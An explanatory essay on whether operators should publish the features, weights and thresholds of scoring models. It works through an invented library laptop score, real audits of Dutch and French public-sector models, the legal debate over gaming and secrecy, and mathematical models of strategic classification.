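# Publishing the Features and Weights of Scoring Models: Auditing, Gaming and the Misuse of Recommendations

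## What a scoring model contains and what can be published about it

A scoring model is a rule that turns measured facts about a person, a file or a document into a number or a class used in a decision. Banks score loan applicants, hospitals score patients, and courts in parts of the United States score people awaiting trial. Welfare offices score claimants to choose whose file to check. The technique is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building such scores by computer, traces it at least to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and demographics and used the total to estimate their chances of "making good or of failing upon parole."

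Some operators keep their scoring models secret, while others publish them in full online. Publication lets auditors look for errors and discrimination, but it also lets the people being scored look for ways to improve their scores. How well either group can do this depends on what the model contains and how much of it the operator publishes.

### From features to a score

A scoring model starts from features, which are measured facts such as a person's age, the number of late payments last year, or whether a document has footnotes. A weight, or coefficient, sets how far a feature moves the score and in which direction. The output is a number, often a probability. If the operator needs a yes or a no, a threshold divides the scores into two groups.

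An invented case shows the arithmetic. A public library lends out laptops and wants to know which ones will come back more than a week late. It takes its past loans and fits a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on three features: the borrower's late returns in the past year (at most three count), whether the library card is less than six months old, and whether the borrower has signed up for text reminders. Out comes this:

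score = −2.2 + (0.80 × late returns) + (0.45 if the card is new) − (0.40 if signed up for reminders)

The −2.2 is the starting point for a borrower with none of the three. The score is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the laptop comes back late divided by the chance that it does not. The library raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score to get the odds, then divides the odds by one plus the odds to get a probability. A borrower with none of the three has odds of 0.11, or a 10% chance of returning the laptop late.

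Raising *e* to the power of a feature's weight gives its odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds when the other features don't change. Each late return multiplies the odds by 2.23, and a new card multiplies them by 1.57. Reminders multiply them by 0.67, which cuts them by a third. A borrower with two late returns, a new card and no reminders has a score of −2.2 + 1.60 + 0.45 = −0.15, which gives odds of 0.86 and a 46% chance of returning the laptop late. If the library asks for a deposit from anyone at 40% or above, she has to pay it. With reminders, her chance would be 37% and she would not have to pay.

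Odds ratios are easy to misread as multipliers of the probability. One more late return doubles the 10% borrower's probability to 20%, but it raises the 46% borrower's only to 66%. Misreading the units causes larger errors, so a list of weights without units is close to useless. In *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, a medical tutorial, a weight of 0.05 per year of age gives an odds ratio of 1.05. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* has a weight of 0.371 for age in a model of high blood sugar, but there one unit is ten years. Anyone who took it for one year would conclude that being twenty years older multiplies the odds by more than 1,600, when the right factor is about 2.1.

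Few librarians want to compute exponentials at the desk, so the library can rewrite the model as a points table. It divides every weight by the smallest one, 0.40, and rounds:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Each late return in the past year (at most three count) | +2 |
| Card less than six months old | +1 |
| Signed up for text reminders | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
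|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a late laptop | 7% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |

The borrower from before has five points, which corresponds to a 45% chance, compared with 46% under the exact model. The threshold becomes "five points or more", and the rounding doesn't move any of the sixteen possible kinds of borrower across it.

Real points tables are made in much the same way. *Pre-AF 13* (2026), which presents a score for a heart-rhythm disorder, divided the coefficients by the smallest one and rounded, so that doctors could use the score on paper at the bedside. SAPS II, an older hospital score, was made by multiplying each coefficient by ten and rounding, according to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015). Some tables were not derived from a regression. A panel of experts chose the five features and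 the points of CHADS2, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk. The estimated risk runs from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can distort the predicted probabilities in ways that are hard to correct afterwards, and proposes having the computer search directly among small whole numbers.

### What an operator can release, from least to most

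In an audit, someone other than the operator examines whether a model is accurate, lawful and fair. For example, a journalist audits the library's score when she checks whether the library demands deposits from immigrants more often than from other borrowers. What she can find out depends on what she has access to.

| What the operator publishes | What an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
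| That the model exists | Whether the law allows it; whom to ask for more | How it works |
| Purpose and error rates | Whether it predicts well enough to justify its use; with figures by group, who bears the errors | Where the errors come from |
| Features | Whether any is unlawful, irrelevant or unreliable | Which ones matter |
| Direction of each effect | Whether a feature pushes the wrong way, for example by penalising people who ask for help | How hard it pushes |
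| Weights | Any one person's raw score; the effect of changing one fact | Which scores trigger action |
| Thresholds | Whether a given person falls above the line, and by how much | How many real people do, and who they are |
| Code | How the system computes each feature and treats missing entries | Whether the past cases behind the weights were sound |
| Training data | Whether the sample was lopsided or the recorded outcomes doubtful | Outcomes nobody ever checked; what officials do with the score |

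Operators differ in how much they publish. The US agency CMS publishes the weights of the model it uses to adjust payments between health insurers, most recently in CMS's *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025). Every point value is public for the Public Safety Assessment, a score for people awaiting trial in the United States. Two or more missed court dates in the past two years, for example, count for four of the seven possible points on the scale for failure to appear, according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). France's family-benefits fund put the code of its current welfare score online only in January 2026, after earlier refusals, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

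The rows are ordered from least to most published, but an auditor can learn more from the information in an early row than in a late one. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a tax-office model that looked for fraud in childcare allowances. The Institute had only counts of right and wrong predictions for different groups, without the features or any way to run the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that those counts served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

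You cannot tell from the weights alone who ends up with high scores. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO scored students to decide which of them to check when they claimed to live away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) prints the complete rule. It takes a number from a table of age and distance to the parents' address, adjusts it slightly for discrepancies in the student's recorded age, and multiplies the result by a factor for the type of education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational track. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. Without the adjustment, an 18-year-old on the lowest vocational track who lived a few streets from their parents scored 100 × 1.2 = 120, while a 22-year-old university student who lived more than fifty kilometres away scored 15 × 0.8 =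 12.

The rule does not include students' origin. The auditors sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups by their features. In the group labelled high risk most often, half the students had the label and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the group labelled least often, 3% had the label and an estimated 10% had that background. The origin percentages are estimates because nobody had data on the origin of individual students; Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for each combination of features. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that investigators had previously worked from surnames. The new figures showed that the score labelled students of non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. They also showed that, after the scoring, DUO's staff picked students with a migration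 background by hand for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students, which disclosing the model could not have revealed.

Data can mislead an auditor too. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health-insurance coverage, and degraded the data step by step. With 1,000 records and a true gap of seven percentage points between Black and white people, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than one sample in ten. Leaving one important feature out of the records could hide a large gap. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, made gaps look smaller than they were, whichever method generated the records. Plain counts of right and wrong predictions remained largely reliable even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, provided there were more than about 5,000 cases. An operator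 that publishes honest counts may therefore give auditors more useful information than one that hands over synthetic records, even if the synthetic records look like the more generous disclosure.

Rotterdam disclosed more than most. The city first gave reporters the code that had trained its welfare-fraud score, the list of variables with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook, and later the trained model itself. It refused to hand over the training data, then accidentally disclosed real rows of it in a file of charts. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, could therefore change one fact about a person, such as gender, and see how the score changed. They could test whether women scored higher than men, but not whether women had committed fraud more often, and they had no error rates by group. Rotterdam had disclosed almost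 everything in the later rows of the table, but only half of the second row.

A language model that grades essays or job applications does not fit the table. It has billions of weights, and no short list of them corresponds to features a reader could name. Its operator can instead publish the prompt, the rubric (the marking scheme), the exact version of the model, and its results on answers that people have already marked. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to such information "outside-the-box" access. They argue that auditors need it because someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs finds only the faults that her chosen inputs happen to reveal.

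### Proxies, gaming and improvement

When the library lends a laptop, it cannot know whether the laptop will come back on time, so it counts past late returns. That count is a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe. Discrimination lawyers also use "proxy" to mean a feature that tracks membership of a protected group. In a 2012 pensions case at the EU's highest court, which Holstege and colleagues cite, part-time work was a proxy for sex because women made up more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers.

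Suppose the borrower at 46% sees the published weights and signs up for reminders. If she gives a phone number she never checks, she avoids the deposit without returning the laptop any sooner. This is gaming, which means changing a feature to get a better score without changing what the score is meant to measure. If the reminders get her to return the laptop on time, the same sign-up is improvement, because it also changes the outcome the library cares about. The library's records on the day she signs up are the same in both cases.

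Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, express this distinction as a formula, subtracting the average true outcome before people adapt to a scoring rule from the average after. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, by their definition, it encourages gaming. Their example is a firm that scores programmers partly on contributions to open-source software. The rule will raise skill if contributing makes people better engineers. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the firm will get more contributions but no more skill. Both cases can produce the same correlation in the firm's data, and therefore the same weight, so people can't determine from the published weight whether the rule will raise skill.

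A score can encourage improvement even if it rests entirely on a non-causal feature, so it is not enough to ask whether the feature is a cause. Miller and colleagues construct such a score, in which faking the feature alone is harder than changing the real quality along with it. Exams work roughly this way. A mark does not make anyone know more, but where cheating is hard, studying is the easiest way to raise it.

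### Advice drawn from a score

A targeted recommendation is advice derived from a score for one case. The library could tell the borrower, "Sign up for reminders and you will pay no deposit," or tell the clerk, "Take a deposit from this borrower." The first is sound advice about the score, but whether it also gets laptops back on time depends on whether reminders work, which cannot be determined from a weight. The second assumes that a deposit is the right response to a 46% risk, and the library's model contains nothing about deposits. The Public Safety Assessment keeps the prediction and the advice to the official in separate documents. The points are the same everywhere, but each local court system writes its own "Release Conditions Matrix", which matches scores to conditions of release, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains, so someone who knows all the points still does not know what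 a judge in a given county will read next to the score.

People call a recommendation "precise" in two largely unrelated senses. One is the accuracy of the prediction, which has two parts, calibration and selectivity. A score is well calibrated if, for example, among borrowers given a 45% risk of returning the laptop late, about 45% do. Its selectivity is how well it separates late returners from punctual ones. The usual measure is AUC, the share of all pairs of one late and one punctual borrower in which the late one has the higher score; random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5.

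The other sense is how specific the advice is. "Sign up for text reminders" is more specific than "be a more reliable borrower." An accurate score can still give a person nothing to act on, for example if it depends mostly on the age of their library card. Very specific advice can also come from a score whose accuracy nobody has established. DUO used its points to help choose which homes to inspect, but it had manual check results for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the audit.

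## The arguments for publishing the weights and for keeping them secret

People who want scoring models published usually argue that outsiders will find errors and bias, that scored people will be able to contest decisions and learn how to do better, and that operators who expect scrutiny will build better models. Some add that openness earns trust. These goals require different disclosures, and some can be met without publishing the weights.

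### What publication is supposed to achieve

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2019) describe an invented parole model that estimates a prisoner's chance of rearrest from prior arrests, past jobs, gang membership and behaviour in prison. The model can go wrong in three ways. A clerk may mistype the number of arrests. The formula may combine the features badly, perhaps because its makers fitted it to too few prisoners. And rearrest is only a stand-in for what the parole board wants to know, which is whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. The prisoner can catch the typing error if he sees his own record, and anyone can object to the use of rearrest once they know that the model predicts it. Publishing the weights helps mainly in finding faults in the formula, and even for that, accurate counts of right and wrong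 predictions may be enough, as they were in the Dutch childcare case.

Amazon trained a model to screen CVs on its own past hiring and discovered in testing that it put women at a disadvantage. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) present this as a warning in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, but it also shows that operators sometimes find bias without outside help. The case for publication rests on the operators that don't test their models, or that test them and don't disclose what they find.

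People need more detail to contest a decision. Suppose the library's records wrongly show two late returns for the borrower with a 46% chance of returning her laptop late. She can complain about the mistake if she knows only the features, but she needs the weights and the threshold to show that correcting it lowers her chance to 15% and that she owes no deposit. People can also contest the use of a feature they can't change. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall applicants for restocking shelves. An applicant who is five foot one can point out that somebody has to stock the bottom shelves.

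People can learn to do better from a published feature when that feature affects the outcome. Someone who hears that lenders look at late payments and at debt relative to salary, and improves both, has probably become a safer borrower. To show how publication could discipline operators, Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a software company that screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. If it had to publish that rule, it would have a reason to switch to grades in software engineering, which are harder to fake and more informative. This incentive is plausible, but they offer no data on how often operators respond this way, and they concede that a better feature may cost too much.

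Experiments have tested the claim about trust, and the results are not encouraging. According to the marketing site WARC, many students complained in 2014 after a professor explained how an algorithm would correct for differences between the assistants marking their papers. One of those students, René Kizilcec, then ran an experiment on the course platform Coursera, where students mark one another's work. In Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), 103 students received their grades with one of three amounts of explanation. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how the algorithm worked. Giving them still more information reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust.

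In a later experiment, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), people wrote about a hundred words and saw a meter's reading of how positive or negative the text was. Some also saw feedback on individual words. Overall, the extra detail lowered people's opinion of the meter's accuracy, though it raised it when the reading clashed with what they expected. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) reports the same pattern, except that people who saw the detail thought less of the meter even when its reading matched their own. Neither experiment repeats Kizilcec's design, and all three studies explained a single result to a single person, which is different from publishing a rule to everybody. One likely reason for the drop is that people who see how a model works also see its mistakes. That makes trust a poor goal for publication, since someone who finds an error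 in a model should trust it less.

### Privacy, complexity and trade secrets

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, Paul de Laat (2017) of the University of Groningen starts from the position that everything should be public, but finds several objections strong enough to move him from it. The easiest to answer is privacy. If operators release the records on which they trained a model, data brokers and others will use them for purposes nobody agreed to. De Laat would give the records only to supervisory bodies that ask for them, and let individuals see their own entries. The objection applies to the training data rather than the weights, since three weights fitted to thousands of library loans reveal almost nothing about any one borrower.

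Another objection is that outsiders would not understand the model. This does not apply to a points table, but De Laat takes it seriously because many modern methods combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and no single tree explains the result. Neural networks are no easier to read. But operators choose which method to use, and Cofone and Strandburg point out that readable models are often almost as accurate. They add that an operator with an unreadable model can still publish what it predicts, where the training data came from and how often it errs. De Laat thinks operators should prefer readable models even if they are somewhat less accurate.

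The argument from trade secrets is harder to dismiss. A company that spends money on a good model will earn less from it if competitors can copy it, and may not build another. When the Consumers Union asked four American insurers for their scoring models, the insurers successfully claimed that the models were trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the argument covers fewer models than operators suggest. If an agency builds its own model, or pays a contractor to build one to order, the public has already paid for it. Secrecy also lasts longer for scoring models than for ordinary products. A competitor can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, but a scoring model produces only separate decisions about thousands of people, and the operator alone may hold the data needed to build another. Cofone and Strandburg accept that some secrecy may still be worth having for accurate, ready-made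 commercial models.

### A test for gaming

Operators most readily object that people would game the model. The IRS, the US tax authority, keeps secret both the formula that picks tax returns for audit and the score each return receives, arguing that cheats would otherwise learn to lower their scores. Credit bureaus make a similar argument. Cofone and Strandburg respond by asking how closely a feature tracks what the operator cares about, how easily scored people can alter it, and whether altering it leads the operator to make wrong decisions.

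A shelf-stocker's height is only loosely related to performance, since a short worker can use a stepladder. But nobody can change their height, so the employer can publish how it scores height without inviting gaming.

Paying debts on time, by contrast, tracks creditworthiness fairly closely. People can change this behavior, though it costs them money. When they do, they usually become better borrowers, so a lender who then approves them has made no mistake. But the result depends on what the feature is used for, so each use has to be tested separately. Some employers also look at applicants' credit records, and Cofone and Strandburg note that there is little evidence linking these to productivity. An applicant who clears her debts to impress an employer has not become a better worker.

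Magazine subscriptions are weak evidence of programming skill, and anyone can buy one, so a company that relies on them when hiring will hire some bad programmers.

In cases between these, how hard it is to alter a feature matters a great deal. If police treat a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling, a smuggler can book two weeks ahead by card. But the card leaves a trail, and smuggling may not allow two weeks' notice. The 2026 article therefore makes the difficulty of altering a feature a separate condition. It also addresses an exception, in which a feature closely tracks the outcome but can still be gamed. Visits to a gang's hideout may identify its members almost perfectly, but the link is accidental, and the gang can break it by moving once it hears that the police are watching.

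Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming stays difficult if an operator lists its model's features but withholds the weights, even when the model is a simple sum. That may hold for a model with hundreds of features, but it seems too optimistic for the library's model. Any borrower can guess that signing up for reminders helps, and she loses nothing by signing up without knowing how much.

The other difficulty arises when scores decide whom to check. One argument is that if the IRS revealed whom it audits, everyone else would cheat more. Those people wouldn't need to alter any feature once they knew they were safe. Under DUO's rule, 22-year-old university students living far from their parents scored well below the high-risk line. They couldn't change their age, but they could have learned from a published table that a false claim was unlikely to attract a visit. Even a feature that people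 can't change can therefore be risky to publish, unless the agency also checks some low scorers at random.

### Does gaming prove the model wrong?

Cathy O'Neil's *Let them game the model* (2012), a post on her blog mathbabe, rejects the objection that people will game a published model. Her main example is the value-added model that New York City used to rate teachers in its public middle and high schools, which counted toward tenure decisions. She argues that if teachers can raise their scores without teaching better, the model measures the wrong thing, and did so even when it was secret. In her view, publishing the model makes this fault easier to see and gives the modellers a reason to fix it.

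O'Neil's readers disagreed with her in the comments. One compared the model to a calculus exam, which can only sample what students know and stops working once they have the questions. Another described rankings of academic journals by citations per article, which some editors found they could climb by adding references to their own journal. The rankers can filter out those references, but the next weakness may be much harder to fix. O'Neil agreed about the exam questions, though she thought students should know which chapters the exam covers. She otherwise kept her position, arguing that if employees start arriving on time to please the model but then take four-hour lunches, the employer learns that the model should measure lunches too.

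The readers have the stronger argument on one point, which is that a measure can work well until people act on it. Citations may have helped librarians judge journals before editors began to chase them, so the later gaming doesn't prove that the ranking was always wrong. Each round of repair also takes time, and people get wrong scores in the meantime. And people chasing a good score may not do what its designers would want. One reader had no credit score because she had always saved up for what she bought, and she would have had to borrow to get one.

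O'Neil is more persuasive on bank regulation. She suggests that regulators make banks assess the risk of standard portfolios, which the regulators would keep changing at random. Banks would know the rule but couldn't prepare for a particular test. Random checks on low-scoring students would work the same way, letting an agency publish its weights without assuring anyone that they won't be checked.

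### Gaming as an excuse

An operator that insists publication would ruin its model may be right, or it may be hiding a bad model, and outsiders can't easily tell which without the information it is withholding. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot see how well the job is being done. Here the public is the principal. Cofone and Strandburg count private lenders and employers as agents too, at least where discrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties to the public, and acknowledge that people disagree about how far those duties go.

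The argument is that an operator pays for improvements to its model, while much of the harm from the model's errors falls on the people it scores. The operator will therefore tend to invest too little, or to fix only the errors that get it into trouble. Disclosure would expose this, so the operator has a motive to resist it. Since it can hardly admit that motive, it can cite the risk of gaming instead.

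To settle the dispute over publishing weights, Cofone and Strandburg want operators to publish their models' error rates, which nobody can game and which help competitors little. They classify errors by their effect on the scored person, as undeserved benefits or undeserved refusals, and break them down by group. The breakdown matters because a model that is wrong about 10% of people overall may be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the total.

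| Errors | What they suggest about the design | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind, in every group | Little cause for suspicion | Usually safe; the operator may plead a fragile feature or a valuable trade secret |
| Many of both kinds | Probable neglect | Nearly everything, since gaming can hardly make the model worse |
| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | The operator may be sparing itself trouble at others' expense | The operator must justify the pattern or disclose more |
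| A moderate number, unequal between groups | Neglect of the weaker group, or bias | The same, with stronger suspicion |

The presumption can be rebutted, because it can be right for a model to make more errors in one direction than the other. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them does more harm than giving them to one that doesn't, so a good model for that purpose should err towards granting them. The pattern of errors also helps test whether the operator's concern about gaming is sincere. Gaming leads to undeserved benefits. If the model already grants many of those and the operator has done nothing about it, the operator's sudden alarm about gaming is hard to believe.

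However, unequal error rates are weaker evidence of bad design than Cofone and Strandburg suggest. Suppose a version of the library's score gives every borrower either a 20% or a 60% chance of a late return, and both figures are exactly right in every neighbourhood. Borrowers at 60% pay a deposit. They make up 50 of the 100 borrowers in one neighbourhood and 20 of the 100 in another. In the first, 20 of the 60 punctual borrowers (33%) pay a needless deposit, compared with 8 of 72 (11%) in the second. The score is equally accurate in both places, and the gap arises because more borrowers return laptops late in the first.

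A presumption of neglect based on such gaps would apply to careful operators as well as careless ones. That is tolerable if it only requires them to explain themselves, which the library could do by publishing how often borrowers at each score were late. Treating the gap itself as proof of neglect would be unfair.

Cofone and Strandburg would have the designers count the errors, because they have the data, and publish their methods along with the results. This leaves the first measurement to the party under suspicion. The records are also incomplete. A bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but never whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and a parole board never learns how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved. Operators are therefore least able to count undeserved refusals, the errors that scored people most want to expose. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing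 a sample of cases more thoroughly, which would help with benefit claims, but a bank would have to lend to some of the people its score rejects to find out whether they repay.

If an operator has no error rates, policymakers would count that against it and look instead at how decisions fall across groups, which they can do without knowing who deserved which decision. They might even ban the model until somebody supplies the figures. Comparing groups can still take considerable work. In the DUO case, neither the agency nor the auditors had data on the origin of individual students, so the auditors needed totals from Statistics Netherlands to measure the disparity. Even then, they had manual check results for only about 1% of the students and could not tell how many of those labelled high risk had done nothing wrong. A presumption of disclosure would need an outside body with access to data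 that operators lack and the power to order checks that operators would not make on their own.

### Oversight bodies instead of the public

De Laat would give such bodies the training data, the model and an account of how officials use it. People affected by a decision would get a full explanation of it. The general public would normally get neither the data nor the weights.

He argues for this by contrast with hotel and restaurant ratings, which he thinks should be completely open. Guests review the quality of the room itself, so a hotelier who learns that cleanliness counts will keep the rooms cleaner. A history of credit card use, however, only predicts whether someone will repay, and people can change it without becoming more reliable. Apart from gaming, he worries that if a security agency announces that its model counts religion or ethnicity against travellers, members of that group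 will feel singled out and everyone else will learn to suspect them. Removing those features may make the model less accurate, so he would rather let only overseers know that it uses them.

That last point also supports publication, since people who are singled out by religion have the strongest claim to know it. The contrast with hotels is also too coarse, because some predictive features are easy to manipulate and others are not, as the three questions about gaming show. De Laat himself notices that people cannot escape their personal characteristics. He says he would open models to the public once designers routinely make them readable and hard to manipulate. A points table based on missed court dates is already readable, and defendants cannot change which dates they have missed. By his own standard, many simple scores could be public now.

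Cofone and Strandburg also accept confidential oversight for models that people really could game, but they warn that an intermediary may serve its own interests too, and that it matters who pays an auditor. They concede that a secret model that people could game is sometimes the best option a society has. But such a model may not stay secret. De Laat expects the explanations given to individuals to offer would-be gamers only a few clues. That is true of one person with one explanation, but Uber's drivers compared notes in online forums and found ways to game the system that assigned their work, and Uber had to keep changing it.

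## Mathematical models of what happens when a scoring rule is disclosed

How many people would game a published rule depends on what a better score is worth to them and how much money or effort it takes to get one. Computer scientists and economists have built models that express both as numbers to work out who would game the rule, how the operator would respond and who would lose. This field is called strategic classification. A classifier here is a scoring model that outputs yes or no.

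### The lender's cut-off

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads. To study such cases in general, they describe a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse) for any set of features. A person whose real features are x then decides whether to show different ones, y, at a cost of c(x, y). She picks the y that gives her the highest value of

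f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from a refusal to an acceptance is worth 2 in these units. She therefore changes her features only if the rule would refuse her as she stands and she can reach an acceptable y for less than 2. Write Δ(x) for the features she ends up showing and h(x) for the correct answer about her. The operator knows the costs, foresees what she will do, and chooses the rule with the highest

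probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

The correct answer depends on x, her features before she changed anything. Nothing she does to change her score makes her a better or worse borrower, so this game allows for gaming but not improvement.

Suppose a lender scores its applicants, and only those who have 600 points or more before any gaming will repay. Each point an applicant adds takes 0.066 units of money or effort. A loan is worth the 1.98 units needed to add 30 points, but not the 2.05 needed to add 31. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts between 570 and 599 adds enough points to reach it and gets a loan they won't repay. The lender can foresee this and publish a cut-off of 630 instead. Applicants who start at 600 can then just reach the cut-off, while those at 599 would need 31 points and won't try. The lender now approves exactly the people it would have approved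 if nobody gamed the score.

The higher cutoff hurts good borrowers who score between 600 and 629. They would have been approved at a cutoff of 600, but now they have to game the score to get the loan they deserve. The lender refuses those who lack the money to do so or don't know how. The table assumes two applicants at every whole score from 550 to 649, one who can add 30 points and one who can't add any.

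| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants who get a loan by gaming | Points the average qualified gamer has to add | Qualified non-gamers whom the lender refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 615 | 15 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 630 | 0 | 9.3 | 30 |

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to find a good rule that uses several features, if the effort or money needed to change them is the amount needed to acquire the new features minus the amount needed to acquire the current ones. Books fit this condition, since someone who has 50 and wants 100 only has to buy 50 more. The operator ranks people by how much effort or money their features take to acquire, then uses past cases to choose a cut-off on that ranking. With enough past cases, the rule's accuracy comes as close as the operator likes to the best that any published rule could achieve against people who game.

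The best accuracy a published rule can achieve may still be poor. If books are nearly free and nothing else predicts success at school, no published rule will work well. Hardt and colleagues accept that their analysis may sometimes show that secrecy is necessary.

### Who pays for the higher cut-off

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave a name to the third column of the table. The "social burden" of a rule is what it costs a deserving person, on average, to get a yes:

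social burden = average of the lowest c(x, y) with f(y) = accept, over everyone who deserves to be accepted

For the lender's gamers, the burden is zero at a cut-off of 600 and about 0.61 at 630 (9.3 points at 0.066 each). Milli and colleagues proved that the burden on deserving people and the operator's accuracy always move together. To become more accurate by allowing for gaming, an operator has to raise its cut-off, which increases that burden. They think most operators should settle somewhere between the cut-off that ignores gaming and the one that defeats it. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid are the least able to improve their paperwork, but false claims also use up scarce supplies.

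The burden of raising a score to qualify also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A larger share of black borrowers who would repay therefore start below any given cut-off, and those who do need more points to reach it. When the researchers raised the cut-off, the gap in burden between the two groups widened for every value they tried for the difficulty of gaining a point. They had to assume those values, and they assumed that a point is equally hard to gain wherever a person starts.

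Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, looked at groups that differ in what gaming costs them. Their main example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, where richer families can pay for coaching that raises a score without making the student better prepared. If τ is the correct cut-off for people who don't game and acceptance is worth 1, the cut-off that sorts a group perfectly after gaming is

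σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1)

σ is the highest score that someone exactly at τ would pay to reach. It is higher for the group with cheap coaching, so a college that must apply one rule to everybody can't set its cut-off at σ for both groups. Any sensible cut-off lies between the two values. Hu and colleagues proved that all the mistakes then favour the group with cheap coaching, since the college admits some of that group's unqualified students and turns away some of the other group's qualified students.

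The lender is in the same position, with cut-offs of 600 and 630 as the two extremes. It makes thirty mistakes at every cut-off in the table, and its choice only determines who is harmed by them. A lender that considers a bad loan worse than a lost customer will choose 630, and only the non-gamers will be harmed.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidising a disadvantaged group can leave it worse off, because the operator reacts to the subsidy. Suppose that one group can add thirty points and the other only ten, and that the lender sets its cut-off at 610 because it is very reluctant to turn away good borrowers. Qualified people in both groups can get in, and so can twenty unqualified people from the first group. The lender then subsidises the second group until its members can add twenty points. It can now raise the cut-off to 620 without losing any good borrowers, and it makes ten fewer bad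 loans. But nobody in the second group gets a loan who didn't get one before, and a member with 615 points, who used to pass without effort, now has to add five. People in the first group also have to add more points or drop out. Only the lender gains, provided the subsidy costs less than ten bad loans.

### Hiding a rule that people try to guess

The lender could leave its cut-off at 600 if applicants knew nothing about the scoring rule and did nothing to change their scores. Hardt and colleagues doubted that applicants would stay uninformed, because rules leak and people can learn a lot from who gets accepted.

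Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, worked out what happens when people do learn, but imperfectly. Each applicant sees how the lender decided some other cases, forms a guess about the rule, and changes her features to suit the guess. The lender has already allowed for gaming, so its hidden cut-off is 630. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as

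error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when people respond to the real rule

Suppose the applicants guess 625. Those from 595 to 624 raise their scores to 625 and stop, and those from 625 to 629 think they are already safe. The lender refuses them all, including thirty good borrowers who would have reached 630 had they known it was the cutoff. If the applicants guess 635 instead, those from 600 to 604 think the loan is out of reach and give up, but all the other qualified gamers get in. Guessing five points too low therefore shuts out six times as many good borrowers as guessing five points too high. In practice many people would add a few points for safety, which would make low guesses less harmful.

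Secrecy can also correct mistakes. In this model, everyone whose result changes would get a yes under the open rule and gets a no under the hidden one, which is the right answer for anyone unqualified. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes, so it must lower the lender's accuracy if the share of people whose results change is more than twice the open rule's error rate. If the open rule misjudges 5% of applicants, for example, secrecy must lower accuracy once it changes more than 10% of the results. Below that level, it may lower or raise accuracy.

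To see how large the effect might be, Ghalme and colleagues took 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another, and simulated applicants who adjusted six features, such as their available credit. Hiding the rule lowered its accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096. The study measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk ratings rather than records of who repaid, and the gaming was simulated. The results therefore show that the effect can be large, but they don't measure its size at a real lender.

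Prosper also recorded which users were friends, and the researchers used these records to study who would guess the hidden rule wrongly. One user would have got a loan with her real features. Since all but one of the contacts she could learn from had been turned down, she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her features to fit it, and lost the loan. When a rule is hidden, people who have few contacts, or whose contacts were mostly turned down, know least about it.

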